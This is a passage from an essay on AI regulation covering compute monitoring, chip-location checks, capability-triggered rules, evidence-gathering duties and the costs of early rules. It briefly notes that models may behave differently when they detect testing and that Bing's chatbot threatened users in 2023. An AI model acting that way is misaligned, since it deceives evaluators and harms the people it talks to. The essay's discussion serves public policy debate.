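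The best evidence for this mechanism comes from research on weather. A 2019 study by Frances Moore and colleagues used more than two billion Twitter posts to compare how often Americans mentioned the weather with local temperatures. People commented less on unusual temperatures when these had also occurred in recent years, and they seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier. Although they commented less, the tone of their posts suggested that extreme temperatures still made them unhappy and that they had not adapted.

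AI could produce the same pattern faster. People may have adjusted their idea of normal as the models improved, which would help explain why fear of an AI catastrophe stayed level. But the polls could look the same if people weren't paying attention, or if they already thought the danger was high in 2023.

The two problems need different remedies. If people are privately worried, a public statement by someone they respect may be enough to make them speak up. If they tend to grow used to AI, it would help more to write down what would count as alarming, before their standards change.

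### Would better tools of control limit freedom?

Douthat's second premise was that progress gives a government the tools to control people. Computing power is the easiest part of frontier AI to monitor. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that hold them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

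A government would need to know who owned the chips and where they were, require developers to report large training runs, and have a way to check the reports. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a kind of fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors could compare these fingerprints with the developer's records to check whether the developer had described the training honestly.

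Export controls have already created some demand for such tools. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby.

An agreement between countries would be harder to enforce. Each government would need to detect cheating early enough to respond, without revealing its own companies' models or military secrets to inspectors. AI training is harder to identify from abroad than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or serving video. A treaty would therefore probably need inspectors or tamper-resistant chips that both sides trusted.

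A comment on Soares's post quotes Yudkowsky's comparison of chips with uranium. Not every country could mine uranium or build the machines to enrich it, which helped a few powers limit the spread of the bomb. The narrow supply chain for AI chips could help in the same way. Unlike uranium, though, chips can become more productive through better software, so a model that needs a giant data centre today may need far less equipment in a few years.

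This affects which kind of regulation the tools suit. If only the most advanced models are dangerous, a government can watch a small number of large sites and leave everyone else alone. If danger begins at a fixed level of ability, cheaper training will eventually let small groups reach that level, and effective control might mean monitoring ordinary people's computers. Waiting could then require a more oppressive regime than acting early, which is a problem for Thiel as well as Douthat.

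But even a narrow tool can be misused. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues from history that the people who control a technology are usually more dangerous than the technology itself. A government that could switch off chips remotely might use that power against a political opponent's company. Tools that answer one question, such as where a chip is, are much easier to limit than AI that can read everybody's messages. Progress is producing both kinds of tool, so it does not by itself favour limited regulation or permanent authoritarian rule.

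### Preparing laws before an alarm

Legislators can shorten the delay by writing bills before one of Kingdon's policy windows opens. This can save years, as it did with the drug laws. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A draft of the bill was ready about two weeks later.

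A draft written in advance may still be a poor fit for the danger that arises. General emergency powers help because they don't require officials to predict exactly what will go wrong. California's November recommendations include ways for the state to respond to AI emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). But a power broad enough to cover an unknown emergency is also easier to abuse.

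### Rules triggered by capability

A legislature can also pass a rule now that takes effect only when a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, a developer might need approval before releasing a model that could carry out a major cyberattack without help. People who think such a model is decades away would have less reason to object, because the rule would place little burden on anyone until then. The trigger would stay the same even as people grew used to each new model.

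The SAFE AI Act takes this approach further than the other federal bills and comes closest to regulating acceleration itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI, the AI testing centre in the Commerce Department, make companies set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

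Such rules need reliable tests, and a test can become too easy for new models, as METR's did. Models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and a company might avoid testing an ability that would trigger new duties. A legislature can also change the trigger when companies are about to reach it, much as the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI just before they were due to apply.

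Laws in Europe and the United States already use the amount of computing power it takes to train a model as a rough measure of its ability. Computing power is easy to measure, but a rule based on it misses dangerous models trained with less and includes some harmless ones trained with more. How much these mistakes matter depends on what the rule requires. Registering a harmless model takes a company a little time, but being barred from releasing it may put the company out of business.

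### Duties to gather evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for rules based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that such demands can prevent governments from getting the evidence. Companies control much of what outsiders know about their models. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for instance, flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

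Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they work. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban on a particular use, but it is a reason to adopt rules about process sooner, because these can reduce the uncertainty. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They also want courts to be able to compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, so a duty to keep records would remove the advantage companies now get from not documenting them.

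When Casper and colleagues surveyed national rules in February 2025, the United States had a government AI safety institute but none of the other measures they surveyed. The three state laws described in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) have since begun to fill the gap. The audits in Illinois do not begin until 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, which is another example of the delay between passing a law and learning from it.

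Thiel might see these duties as a first step toward much heavier control. Casper and colleagues accept that the duties could lead to stricter rules, but only if the evidence persuaded people that such rules were necessary. That is a reasonable answer in a democracy, though it underestimates the influence of agencies that want to expand. Supporters of strict rules may have the opposite worry, that politicians will keep asking for more evidence to avoid acting on what they already have.

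### The cost of acting too early

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This supports taking some precautions against an AI catastrophe even if most experts think it improbable. But Thiel could apply the same rule to the risk of a permanent world tyranny, so the rule cannot settle which precautions are worth their risks.

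Early rules may also address the wrong danger. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that officials once worried that passengers on fast steam trains would run out of oxygen, but overlooked the danger of exploding boilers. Since governments can revise rules as they learn more, the two do not conclude that regulation should wait. Collingridge similarly advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. But Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that regulators tend to keep old rules even after the evidence has changed.

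Rules can also protect the companies that already dominate an industry. A safety team and an annual audit cost a start-up a larger share of its revenue than they cost OpenAI. Exempting smaller developers, as New York does for some of its reports, reduces the problem for disclosure rules. The problem is harder to avoid with a licence like the one in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Large companies would have more money and experience to get through that process, and could lobby to make it harder for others.

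One safeguard is to make a law expire unless legislators renew it, which forces them to review what it has achieved. They may still change nothing, as the Patriot Act's expiring provisions showed.
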